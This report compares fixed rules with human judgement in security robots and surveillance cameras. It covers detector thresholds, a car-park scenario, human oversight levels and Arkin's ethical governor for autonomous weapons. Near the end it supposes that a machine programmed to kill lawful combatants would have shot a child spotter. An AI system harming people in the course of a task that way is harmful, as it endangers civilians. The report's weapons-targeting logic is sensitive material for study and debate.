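# Rule-Following and Situational Judgement in Autonomous Security and Guard Robots

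## What guarding involves and how a security robot decides

A security robot patrols or watches a site and detects, warns or reports with little or no moment-to-moment human control. The best-known model is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. It is about five feet tall and weighs 400 pounds, according to ASIS International's *Force Multiplier*, and it rolls at walking pace around car parks, campuses and shopping centres. Fixed cameras with loudspeakers now do much of the same work and reach their decisions in much the same way, so this report covers them too. The patrol-robot trade is small. Reporters from the non-profit Proof News, writing in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, found evidence of at least 21 deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 have ended.

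Security robots work by rule-following, which means acting on conditions fixed in advance, such as "if a person is present after closing time, issue a warning". Employers also expect human guards to use situational judgement, which means deciding what to do from the particular features of a case, including those no rule mentions. People inside and outside the trade disagree about whether a machine can exercise this judgement and whether it should.

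### The guard's work

A guard on patrol observes, interprets what he sees, decides what to do, acts, and reports. *Patrol Procedures* (Cobbler, 1999), the text North Carolina uses to train its guards, divides the work slightly differently, into observing, gaining knowledge, preventing, correcting and reporting. The other tasks depend on gaining knowledge. A guard can learn something from an open door only if he knows it should be shut, and a light in an office matters if the office is usually dark. Cobbler is describing context, the facts that change what an observation means, such as who a person is, why they are there and what has just happened.

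The guard then decides what to do. In Cobbler's example, a guard who finds a fire might put it out himself if it is small, but sounds the alarm if it is large. The text tells trainees to analyse the situation and choose the appropriate action, but it doesn't specify how large a fire must be before they should sound the alarm.

Some training defines the job more narrowly. Direct Guard Services' *Observations and Report Writing* tells guards that their role after an offence is to observe and report, and that police and employers want facts from them and will draw their own conclusions. This division is harder to keep than it looks, because a guard who reports an open door has already concluded that someone should have closed it.

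Much of what a guard does comes from the post orders, the written instructions for a site. Shield of Steel, an American guard company, says these typically cover when to patrol, which doors to check, how to handle a trespasser and whom to call when the fire alarm goes off. A US Army text, *Instructions To The Security Force*, also calls for the orders for each permanent post to cover its hours, weapons and equipment, and the use of force, and it provides for temporary orders in unusual situations. Even detailed orders can leave the guard to judge whether a man by the fence is a trespasser. Shield of Steel's auditor, who has a commercial interest in selling guard services, estimates that about 70% of the post orders he reviews are too vague, too long or out of date.

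Post orders don't cover every situation, so GuardCourse.ca's *Security Procedures* tells students to follow them but also to take whatever action best protects people, property and information when they meet something out of the ordinary. This gives guards discretion, the freedom to enforce a rule, bend it or let it go, though that freedom is always limited because the guard has an employer. In *Private security discretion*, Kostara and White (2023) studied how door supervisors at night-time venues deal with serious incidents, and found that moral discretion was straightforward where the economic rules of the job and ordinary moral standards agreed.

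### A rule for a car park

Suppose the post orders for a car park set closing time at 22:00 and require the robot to warn anyone present after that, then call the police if they are still there 60 seconds later.

In *A new era in property protection*, Reinharz (2023), who runs the security robot maker Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD), gives an unauthorised person in a parking lot after working hours as an example of what a customer might program a robot to handle. The camera and alarm company Verkada recommends almost the same rule. Its *Configure AI-Powered Deterrence* has the customer draw one zone where any detected person sets off a spoken warning, and over it a second zone where anyone who stays for a minute sets off an alarm.

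A security robot is on duty in a car park one night after closing, with only its rule to guide it. Four people are there: a thief, a nurse returning to her car from a late shift, a woman hiding from a man who has attacked her, and a man who has collapsed.

### From the sensors to the warning

The robot's decision starts with its sensors. According to Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Knightscope K5 robot*, the K5 has four cameras that give it a 360-degree view in daylight or darkness, plus four microphones and a public address system. Other sensors on such robots detect heat, number plates and the signals of nearby phones.

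The camera images go to a detector, a program trained on many labelled pictures. In each frame it draws a box around anything resembling a known kind of object and attaches a label and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.70". A single frame is unreliable, so the software usually waits for several. Frigate's *Filters*, part of the manual for an open-source camera program, gives an example in which any frame scoring below 0.60 is scored as zero, and the median score must reach a threshold of 0.85 before the program accepts the object as a person. The first three frames score 0.70, 0.55 and 0.85. With the second scored as zero, the median is 0.70, so the program does not yet accept the object as a person, even though the third frame reached the threshold on its own. After the fourth frame the median is 0.875, and the program accepts it.

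A score of 0.875 means that the pixels look a lot like a person. It doesn't indicate why the person is there, and no later step in the chain produces a number that does.

Once the software detects a person, it applies the site rule, which is usually based on place, time and duration. Knightscope's customers choose during installation where and at what hours a detected person should produce an alert, according to the company's *Integrating Robots Into Post Orders* (2021). The way duration is measured also has to be defined. In Verkada's *Configure Camera Alarm Trigger Events*, the timer starts when the bottom centre of the box around the person, normally the feet, enters the zone. It runs for one minute by default and resets if the camera loses the person or the feet leave the zone for more than four seconds.

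In the last step, the system gives a warning, alerts somebody or does nothing. Verkada's first message plays about three seconds after the trigger. In an example published by Verkada (2026), a second message mentions the person's red hoodie and backpack, followed by a final warning and then an alarm. The customer can set the alarm to sound a siren, bring a live agent onto the loudspeaker, notify the site's staff or call the police.

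### What the rule does to four people

The rule was written for thieves, and it works fairly well against them. A thief hears the warning and runs, or he stays and the police get a call. But a thief who needs only forty seconds hears the warning and still gets away with what he took, and one who comes at 21:50 isn't even warned. If the robot's clock works like Verkada's, a thief can also restart the minute by stepping out of the zone for five seconds. The rule is therefore under-inclusive, meaning that it misses some of the cases it was meant for.

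The nurse has done nothing wrong, but the robot warns her anyway, and it calls the police if she spends more than a minute looking for the keys to her own car. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning it covers a case it was not meant for. A human guard would probably notice her uniform or remember her from the night before.

The warning endangers the woman in hiding. A loudspeaker addresses her, perhaps describes her clothes, and orders her out of her only cover, all within earshot of the man looking for her. A minute later the robot calls the police, whom she needs, but it reports an intruder. The rule is over-inclusive because it treats her as a trespasser. If its purpose is to keep people on the site safe, it is also under-inclusive, because it has no provision for somebody in danger.

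The collapsed man can't obey a warning. With luck, the robot calls the police after a minute, and officers sent to remove a trespasser find someone who needs an ambulance. But the robot may do nothing. According to the current manual for the object detector made by the camera company Axis, people need to move through the scene for at least two seconds in a somewhat upright position to be detected. The software may never classify a man who fell at 21:55 and has lain still since as a person.

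More specific rules can solve some of these cases. A list of staff number plates would let the nurse go home undisturbed, and another rule could cover people on the ground. The robot that began a trial at a Kuala Lumpur bus terminal in June 2026 can detect them, according to the security contractor's chairman, quoted in The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*. The woman in hiding is a harder case, because somebody crouching behind a car to escape an attacker looks very much like somebody crouching there to steal from it. A rule that lets the first alone will let the second alone too, unless some further fact tells them apart.

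### False alarms and misses

A detector can cause both false alarms, which report threats that are not there, and misses, which are failures to report real ones. Axis lists insects on the lens, headlights in heavy rain, human-sized animals and a small van half hidden by a wall as possible causes of false alarms in its software, and fog, glare, poor light and a noisy image as reasons for late or missed detections. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases the risk of misses. Frigate's manual explains that a threshold set too low accepts objects that merely resemble a person, while one set too high rejects real people whose scores never reach it.

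The nurse is a different kind of false alarm. The system correctly detected a person in the car park after 22:00. The error was in treating anyone there at that hour as a threat, which whoever wrote the rule had decided weeks earlier. A more accurate detector would only report her more reliably. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, which describes a student project on Knightscope-type robots, gives people playing frisbee as its example of a false alarm, and this is the same kind of error. Claims about a system's accuracy need some care because they usually concern the detector, while most of what goes wrong for these four people happens after detection.

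### Three systems called rule-based

People use "rule-based" for three different kinds of machine, and those who argue about security robots often misunderstand each other because they mean different kinds.

The oldest kind uses only hand-written conditions. Axis's Loitering Guard raises an alarm if anything moves around inside a marked area for too long, with filters for swaying foliage and small animals. It does not distinguish people from other moving objects. Axis says in its published answers to customers that its applications of this type react to most movement of pixels, whatever the object is. In the car park, such a system would respond to the thief, the nurse and a large dog, but not to the man on the ground or the woman keeping still.

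Another kind of system, traced step by step above, combines a trained detector with a fixed response. A machine-learning model identifies what is in the picture, and a hand-written rule determines what to do about it. The system can fairly be called both "AI" and rule-following, because it uses learning for detection but not for choosing the response.

The newest kind uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video along with text and answers in text. Its rules are written in ordinary sentences. Frigate's *Review Summaries* prints the program's default instructions for such a model, which must grade each event 0 for normal, 1 for suspicious or 2 for a critical threat. An event involving known people gets 0 at any hour, and one involving break-in tools, weapons or violence gets 2. An unidentified person near vehicles or buildings between 23:00 and 05:00 always gets 1,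 "regardless of activity or duration".

That last instruction shows how much rule-following can survive inside a model that reads and writes. At 23:30 the nurse, the woman in hiding and the collapsed man all get the same grade, unless the owner has registered the nurse as a known person. The model may well be able to describe a man lying motionless on the tarmac, and its written summary could alert a human reader to him, but its instructions forbid it to let what he is doing change the grade. The default text has a gap as well. Its daytime provisions end at 22:00 and its night-time ones begin at 23:00, so for the first hour after this car park closes, an unidentified person who is merely walking to her car falls under no provision. In that hour the model has to use something like judgement, because the drafting has run out, much as it does for a guard. (None of this would help with a live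 warning. Frigate requests the summary only when the activity has ended.)

Most patrol robots have used a trained detector that feeds rules set by the customer, with a person at the end of the chain. Security systems are now also starting to use language-capable models. Motorola Solutions (2026) announced camera alerts that security staff write in everyday language, such as "blocked fire exit". In the recommended set-up for Verkada's talking cameras, a detected person and a timer still determine when the camera speaks, while a model composes the second and third messages. In research, *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) put a vision-language model on a patrolling robot and reported correct results in 114 of 125 trials (91.2%), after which the system set off simulated phone calls, emails and sirens. That percentage does not separate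 false alarms from misses, a distinction a guard would want to know.

RAD's sales pitch has changed quickly. In April 2023 Reinharz wrote that robots could not tell whether a loitering group was a genuine threat or just some friends, and that a human guard should go and check. By November 2024 his company was selling a speaking AI agent to do the work of control-room staff, which SecurityInformed describes as reviewing footage, assessing the situation and choosing a response. The next year RAD was presenting the full replacement of human guards as only a matter of time, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD's autonomous security robots make their debut at ISC West 2025* (2025). These are a vendor's statements about its own products, so they are better evidence of what is for sale than of how well it works.

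### Where the person sits

A machine with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action. When the human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Knightscope's 2021 description of a night-time alert is close to a pure case of a human in the loop. The robot detects someone in a closed area and sends an alert. An operator then opens the live video, stops the robot, plays a recorded message and, when the person does not leave, tells him over the intercom that the site is closed. This operator could look at the nurse and say good night. In Verkada's arrangement, the messages play before anyone approves them. A guard who is watching the screen and can stop them is on the loop. If nobody is watching, no human is in or on the loop until the alarm goes off.

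The company's current model mixes the two. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* sets out seven levels of escalation. At the first three, machines detect events, AI agents close the routine ones and automated voice warnings go out, all without a person. Human analysts then verify whatever the machines have passed up, and a supervisor, whom the company calls "the accountable human in the loop", takes the command decisions. Knightscope's own figure for the share of events that the software closes by itself is 90%. It matters which events those are, because the analysts see only what the software passes up. An analyst at the fourth level can correct a false alarm that appears on his screen, but if the software has filed the collapsed man under routine events, nobody at a higher level will review the case.

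A person in the loop may also provide less oversight than the diagram suggests, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The stakes are highest with an armed sentry, a fixed or mobile guard system fitted with a weapon, whether or not a person must approve each shot. An armed sentry that can identify, select and engage targets without further human action once activated is an autonomous weapon system.

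### Four views

People who have thought about cases like these tend to take one of four positions. Defenders of fixed rules hold that a machine which applies the same published rules to everyone is fairer and more predictable than a guard who decides case by case, and that bad rules should be replaced with better ones. Their opponents hold that guarding requires judgement that no set of rules can capture, however long, so a machine that only follows rules should not make a guard's decisions. Many robot makers and security firms want machines to watch and report, and people to decide what to do. The most recent view is that models trained on enough scenes and language can learn to interpret a situation much as a good guard does, and could in time make the decisions too.

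## The case for fixed rules applied consistently

Defenders of fixed rules point out that fatigue, emotion and personal ties can change how a human guard acts. At four in the morning he is tired, and he may be frightened of a stranger, friendly with a regular, or still angry about something a driver said at midnight. A security robot does not tire or panic, and it has no grudges or friends on the site. If the rule for a hospital car park is to warn anyone present after 22:00, the robot gives the chief executive the same warning as a nurse.

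A rule is also easier to inspect than a guard's habits. A site manager can read it, run last month's recordings through it to see whom it would have warned, and then change it. If a 60-second limit is too short for people looking for their keys, one edit can lengthen it the same night at every site that uses the rule. Retraining forty guards takes longer, and it is harder to tell whether it worked. This advantage applies only to the hand-written part of the system, though. Nobody can read a trained detector line by line, so a manager can only test it on examples and hope that they resemble what the robot will meet.

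Applying a bad rule consistently repeats the same mistake on every shift and at every site, not just on one bad guard's shifts. Defenders of fixed rules count this as an advantage because a repeated error has a single cause and is easier to notice, provided somebody hears about it. The nurse will probably complain, but a woman driven out of hiding by a loudspeaker may never tell the site what happened.

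### Rules and standards

This argument is much older than robots. Lawyers call it the choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes the deciding facts in advance, as in "nobody may be in the car park after 22:00". A standard lets whoever applies it decide which facts matter, as in "nobody may be in the car park at night without good reason". The nurse has a good reason, so she satisfies the standard but breaks the rule. The advantage of the rule is that she can predict what will happen to her. She can read the closing time on a sign, then park elsewhere or ask the hospital to change the time. Under the standard, she has to guess what that night's guard will accept as a good reason.

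Rules are also easy to enforce. Enforcing the 22:00 rule requires a clock and a view of the car park, whereas enforcing the standard requires somebody to stop the nurse, question her and weigh her answer. Most of the work in a rule comes at the start, when its author has to think through the cases. That work is worthwhile where the same situation keeps coming back, as it does in a car park every night.

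Human guards can be biased or inattentive, and a "good reason" standard lets them believe one driver and doubt the next, perhaps without noticing why. A rule based on the hour leaves far less room for prejudice but doesn't remove it, because whoever writes the rule also chooses whom it affects. A 22:00 closing time, for example, applies to everyone but mostly affects people who work late.

Predictable rules have a drawback in security work that they lack in most of the law. Thieves can learn any rule that honest visitors can, and a thief who has read that the police call comes after 60 seconds will plan to leave within 50. A site can partly avoid this problem by publishing its closing time but keeping the length of the timer secret.

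Rules also have to be taught to the soldiers who follow them. Rules of engagement are the orders that govern when soldiers may use force. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued that the method of imparting them to individual soldiers and Marines relied too heavily on a "legislative" model of controlling behaviour, and that the problem was one of training. A machine needs no such training, since it carries out the text as drafted. Defenders of rules see this as an advantage, but it is also a danger, because the machine will execute a drafting error that a well-trained soldier may spot.

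Security vendors make a commercial case for fixed rules. Setting up a Knightscope robot requires the customer to specify zones and timers, which improves on vague post orders such as "keep an eye on the east side." The company's claim that its software closes 90% of events by itself is weaker support, because that figure measures how much work the software takes off the staff and could be the same even if the software closed half of those events wrongly.

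### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The most developed argument that a rule-bound machine could outperform a person concerns war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

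Arkin argued that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, and if that is the wrong choice, the army may lose only a machine. A robot also does not feel the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. Arkin hoped to avoid "scenario fulfilment" too, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. He cited it as a likely factor when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to acquire better sensors than soldiers have and to combine information from more sources, faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their misconduct, and its presence alone might restrain them.

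Some of this applies to a car park. A guard who confronts a stranger alone at night has reason to be afraid, and may do something stupid as a result. The point about scenario fulfilment applies poorly. If a system's only response to a person after 22:00 is a trespass warning, its designers have built scenario fulfilment in, because the system treats everyone as an intruder whatever else the camera shows.

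For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relied on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. The Army Surgeon General's office commissioned it at the request of the commanding general there, and a team conducted it between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Harben (2007) reported for the army, in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, that the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Earlier teams had studied mental health, but this was the first to also ask about ethical conduct.

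About 10% of those who took part said that they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or needlessly hit or kicked someone. The rate was nearly twice as high among soldiers who reported high levels of anger or combat, or who screened positive for a mental-health problem, as among those who did not. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to obtain important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin also took these figures from the survey:

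| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

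The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, say that 44% of soldiers in the same survey would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, while Arkin's figure implies 55%. The lower figure makes the soldiers look worse, so it does not weaken his argument. Most of the answers also concern attitudes rather than conduct. The acting Army surgeon general emphasized this in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, saying that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That is hard to reconcile with the tenth who said they had mistreated someone or damaged property.

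The survey is evidence that soldiers under stress break rules, but it included no robots, so it can't show whether robots would do better. Soldiers' conduct can also change. In the winter of 2007–08, one American division in Iraq gave its soldiers 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which their own leaders discussed scenes from war films with them. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after. The share reporting needless damage to private property fell from 13.6% (54 of 397) to 5.0% (21 of 421), and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so something else may explain part of the change. Even so, a robot that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 may not behave better than soldiers who have had this training. The strongest predictor of misconduct, however, was the frequency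 and intensity of combat, which fits Arkin's view that war puts people in conditions they cannot handle.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a component called the ethical governor to make a robot follow the rules. It is named after the device James Watt used to regulate the speed of steam engines. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and every lethal action has to pass through it.

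When the software proposes to attack a vehicle, the governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple assertions such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". The robot's perception system is supposed to give each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty score. If the score is below a threshold chosen before the mission, the target is ineligible.

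The governor next retrieves the constraints in force, which are either prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a hospital, or obligations, such as a requirement to attack enemy convoys. Prohibitions from the laws of war are in a long-term store that nobody can change without two-key permission, while the mission's rules of engagement are in a short-term store. Each constraint has a logical form for the software to evaluate and an English description for the operator. The prohibition protecting cultural property, for example, has the logical form "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark", where "discriminated" means identified with enough certainty.

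The software checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if the condition for any of them is true. If none is true, it checks the obligations, and the robot fires only if at least one of them requires the attack.

An attack that gets this far must still pass a check on the harm it would do. The governor starts with the most effective weapon for the target and considers the positions from which the robot could release it. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the structural damage and casualties for each of the others, and keeps the one with the least harm. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. In the prototype, level 1 allowed no collateral damage, level 2 allowed low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. If the harm is above the limit, the governor tries a less effective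 weapon, and if no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

Put formally, let F be the set of active prohibitions, O the set of active obligations, H(a) the estimated harm of an action a, and L(n) the limit for a target of importance n. Then:

a is permitted only if every f in F is false, at least one o in O is true, and H(a) ≤ L(n).

When the governor blocks an attack, it sends a suppression signal to the last gate before the weapons, and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed so that the planning software or a human commander can look for another course of action.

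In one test case, a drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Most people would want this result, but the evidence listed for the scene includes a gathering of soldiers near a landmark and no funeral. The landmark prohibition would not have protected the same soldiers if they had been burying a comrade in an open field.

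In the other case, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibits the attack outright, and an obligation to engage convoys is in force, so whether the attack is permitted depends on the estimated harm. The governor rejects a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, then finds one that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because the limit for this target allows some civilian harm, and it gives the operator no further chance to consider whether destroying the convoy justifies the risk to the people in the taxi.

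### What the simulation tested

The tests took place in a computer simulation, with hypothetical weapon statistics and limits on collateral damage that the researchers describe as purely hypothetical. They had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The tests therefore showed that the governor's checks work when it is given the facts. The researchers acknowledged that they were assuming a machine could obtain those facts on a battlefield.

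In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the result "baby-steps" and says that a system fit for the field is far off. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. The US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

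The prototype dates from 2009, so it is outdated in machine perception, but the design has lasted better because it doesn't depend on any particular sensor. By the time Arkin contributed a chapter to a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), researchers had adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot. Using rules from occupational-therapy manuals, the robot steps in when relations between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver go wrong. Arkin still described the field as in its very early stages, with battlefield use likely "a decade or two away".

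Arkin has long thought the design would suit ordinary service robots. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, which he wrote with Ulam and Wagner, argues that the need to enforce moral standards extends well beyond war. When Weng asked him in an interview whether the framework could govern robots whose actions are risky but not lethal, he said he believed so. Security robots are an obvious candidate for the framework.

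### Repairing the car-park rule

In the car park, the closing-time rule requires the robot to give a spoken warning and then call the police, but it doesn't specify when the robot must not do so. A defender of rules would say that the nurse, the woman in hiding and the collapsed man are reasons to add such prohibitions.

An exception that exempts staff from warnings is easy to write, but the robot then has to establish that the nurse is staff, and it can't do that by watching her cross the car park. A list of number plates identifies her car, but until she reaches it and unlocks it, the cameras show only somebody walking among parked vehicles, as a thief might. The hospital could have her tap a badge at the staff exit, and the robot could exempt one person coming from that door for the next five minutes. This works if the cameras can follow her the whole way without losing her behind a van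 or confusing her with someone else. If they confuse her with a thief, the robot will exempt the thief and warn the nurse.

No sensor on the robot can establish why a woman is crouching behind a car. When two situations look the same, a careful drafter can look for a response that does little harm in either. If somebody is crouching or keeping still behind a vehicle, the rule could keep the loudspeaker silent and have the robot alert an operator, with instructions to tell the police that a person may be hiding. The system then only has to detect posture, position and stillness, which a camera can in principle do if it can see her. The same response is tolerable for a thief because the police are still called, although a warning might have scared him away at once and a silent call leaves him time to steal. This is probably the best answer a defender of rules has to the hardest of these cases.

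The collapsed man needs a separate rule. If a person is on the ground and has not moved for ten seconds, the robot should skip the warning and call an ambulance. This rule should apply at all hours, since he may have fallen at 21:55. The system has to recognise a human body lying down, which a detector designed for upright, moving people may not do, and distinguish it from a coat or a roll of carpet. It will still make mistakes. If a thief is lying under a car to saw off its catalytic converter, only his still legs may be visible to the camera, and the robot will call an ambulance, but that error does far less harm than leaving a sick man on the tarmac.

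The rules also need an order of priority. If the nurse collapses on the way to her car, one exception requires the robot to leave her alone and another requires it to call for help. Arkin's chapter for UNODA lists such conflicts among the known difficulties of machine ethics, along with principles that are too abstract, conditions whose meaning shifts with the context, and conclusions too vague to carry out. The drafter can settle this conflict by putting medical emergencies first. Opponents say there will always be another exception to write, but the repaired rule still treats three of the four people much better than the original did. To apply it, however, the robot needs many more facts than the presence of a person and the time, including a badge record, an unbroken track across the car park, the person's posture and a judgement about whether something on the ground is alive.

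### When the facts are wrong

The main objection to the governor is that it depends on the accuracy of the facts it receives. If the perception system labels a farmer as a combatant, the robot can still kill him even if every later check runs without error. Sensors may also be unable to detect some of the facts the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a soldier must understand a person's intentions to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening enemy, and that a robot could not do this.

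Arkin replies that a machine should hold fire when it is unsure. Soldiers often cannot risk waiting, but a robot can take that risk on the civilian's behalf, following what he calls a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. The governor's certainty threshold is meant to apply this strategy by making doubtful targets ineligible. The robot can then move closer or look from another angle until the doubt clears up.

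This reply works when doing nothing is the safe choice, as it usually is for a weapon pointed at a stranger, though not for a sentry protecting people from an attacker. For a security robot, doing nothing is often dangerous. If the robot can't tell whether a shape on the ground is a man or a coat, holding back could leave a man to die, so under that rule doubt should trigger a call. The drafter has to decide separately for each response whether uncertainty should trigger or prevent it.

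The reply also depends on uncertain cases getting low confidence scores. A threshold catches only low-scoring errors, and a detector can give a high score to a mistake. In the nurse's case there is no detection error to catch, because the robot under the original rule has correctly detected a person in the car park after 22:00, with a score of 0.875.

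## The case that guarding needs judgement no rule can hold

The nurse gets a warning because she fits the rule: she is a person, and it is after 22:00. Opponents of fixed rules believe that any rule will treat somebody like this, however much care its author takes, and that a machine which only follows rules should therefore not make a guard's decisions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule picks out cases by general features, such as "person", "vehicle" or "after 22:00".
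2. Some cases have those features although applying the rule to them does nothing for its purpose, or works against it. Other cases lack the features although the purpose covers them.
3. Telling which cases these are takes an understanding of what the rule is for.
4. A further rule, written to pick them out, would also rely on general features and would go wrong in the same way.
5. So a machine with any number of rules will still meet cases that it gets wrong and that somebody who understood the purpose would get right.

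Defenders of fixed rules can accept that rules cover some cases they should not and miss others they should cover, but they dispute that their proposed repairs must always fail. Even if guarding needs judgement that no rule can hold, it does not follow that machines should not decide, because a guard who understands a rule's purpose can still make mistakes, possibly more than a machine following the rule would.

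### Vehicles in the park and sleepers in the station

The best-known version of the argument comes from an exchange in the Harvard Law Review. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of settled cases, or people could not use rules to communicate, and that there is a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it. A judge faced with roller skates cannot get the answer from the word "vehicle" and has to consider what the rule ought to achieve.

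In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Lon Fuller of Harvard challenged the idea that a rule has a core of cases its words alone can settle. He imagined a park where vehicles are banned and some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal as a memorial. Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the truck would count as a vehicle in ordinary talk, so the difficulty does not come from a vague word. Fuller claimed that nobody can say whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for.

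His other example is closer to guarding. A law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train. He was sitting upright, but the officer heard him snoring gently. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but had not yet fallen asleep. The wording of the law covers only the passenger. If the law's purpose is to stop people using the station as a bedroom, a judge should let the passenger go and fine the other man. A camera system that detected sleep perfectly would flag the passenger and ignore the other man.

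A defender of Hart could reply that the passenger did break the rule, but a sensible officer would let him off. Either way, a guard needs judgement, whether to interpret the rule or to decide whether to enforce it, and a machine that carries out the text does neither.

The disagreement matters for a popular design in which the machine handles clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a person. If doubt comes mainly from borderline words, as with Hart's roller skates, a detector might pick it up, because something that only half resembles a vehicle should get a middling score. But Fuller's truck would score as high as any other truck. The nurse scores 0.875, and so does the woman in hiding if the camera has a clear view of her. A machine that refers cases to a person only when its identification is uncertain would never refer either of them.

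### Adding another exception

A defender of rules can add an exception for each awkward case, so the argument depends largely on whether the exceptions ever run out. The repaired car-park rule exempts anyone who has just tapped a badge at the staff exit. If the man the woman is hiding from also works at the hospital, he can tap his badge and search between the cars for five minutes without a warning from the robot. The drafter could end the exemption for anyone who doesn't walk straight to a car. The robot would then warn the attacker, but it would also once again warn a nurse who has forgotten where she parked.

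A drafter who writes a rule's purpose into its text turns the rule back into a standard. If the robot must warn anyone present after 22:00 "unless they have a good reason to be there", it needs some way to tell a good reason from a bad one, which is the ability the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

I don't think this proves as much as opponents of rules sometimes want.

The regress makes it doubtful that any finite list of conditions could always be right, though one might still fail only once a year. Each added exception may leave fewer cases unhandled than the last, and on most nights nobody is hiding in the car park. But thieves look for the cases a rule misses, so those cases come up more often than they would by chance. And in the rare cases here, the woman and the collapsed man, a mistake could lead to someone's death.

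### Soldiers who held their fire

Writers on autonomous weapons have collected cases in which a person did better than the rules or the equipment would have. Several come from *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

One of his cases is Stanislav Petrov, who was monitoring a new satellite warning system in a Soviet bunker in September 1983 when it reported an American missile launch, then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Petrov wondered why the United States would start a war with only five missiles, when a real surprise attack would be massive. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing, and then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected from cloud tops had caused the alarm.

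A machine that reported whatever passed its threshold would have had no model of why somebody might attack, and so none of what a real attack would look like. But a designer could have caught the same error with a rule requiring confirmation from the ground radars. Petrov's judgement was good, but he was also lucky, since he himself put the odds of a real attack at even.

The other case is Scharre's own. In the spring of 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, looking for routes that Taliban fighters used. A farmer spotted them. Then a girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and slowly circled them, glancing in their direction. They heard chirping that they took for her whistling to the goats, and later realised that it came from a radio she was using to report their position. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the team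 killed them or drove them off. The gunfire brought the villagers out, and the team called for extraction when an unfriendly crowd gathered below.

Back at the safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do differently next time, and nobody suggested shooting the girl. They knew without discussing it that this would have been wrong. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it, because the laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant and she was taking part in hostilities by spotting for the enemy. He writes that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her.

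The story is weaker evidence against rules in general than it first appears. A one-line rule could forbid attacks on small children. Scharre's imaginary machine also treats a permission as an order. The law lets a soldier attack a combatant but does not oblige him to attack every one he sees, and Arkin's governor would have fired only if an active obligation required it. The team also did not recognise the radio until later. Until then, a cautious machine could have applied the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which treats a person as a civilian when their status is in doubt.

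The machine would have lacked much of what people know without being told. The soldiers needed no written ban, because none of them would have considered the act. A machine has only the prohibitions that somebody thought to include, and drafters rarely think to forbid what they cannot imagine anyone doing. Once they wrote the ban, they would soon face a hard exception, such as a child walking up to a checkpoint with a bomb.

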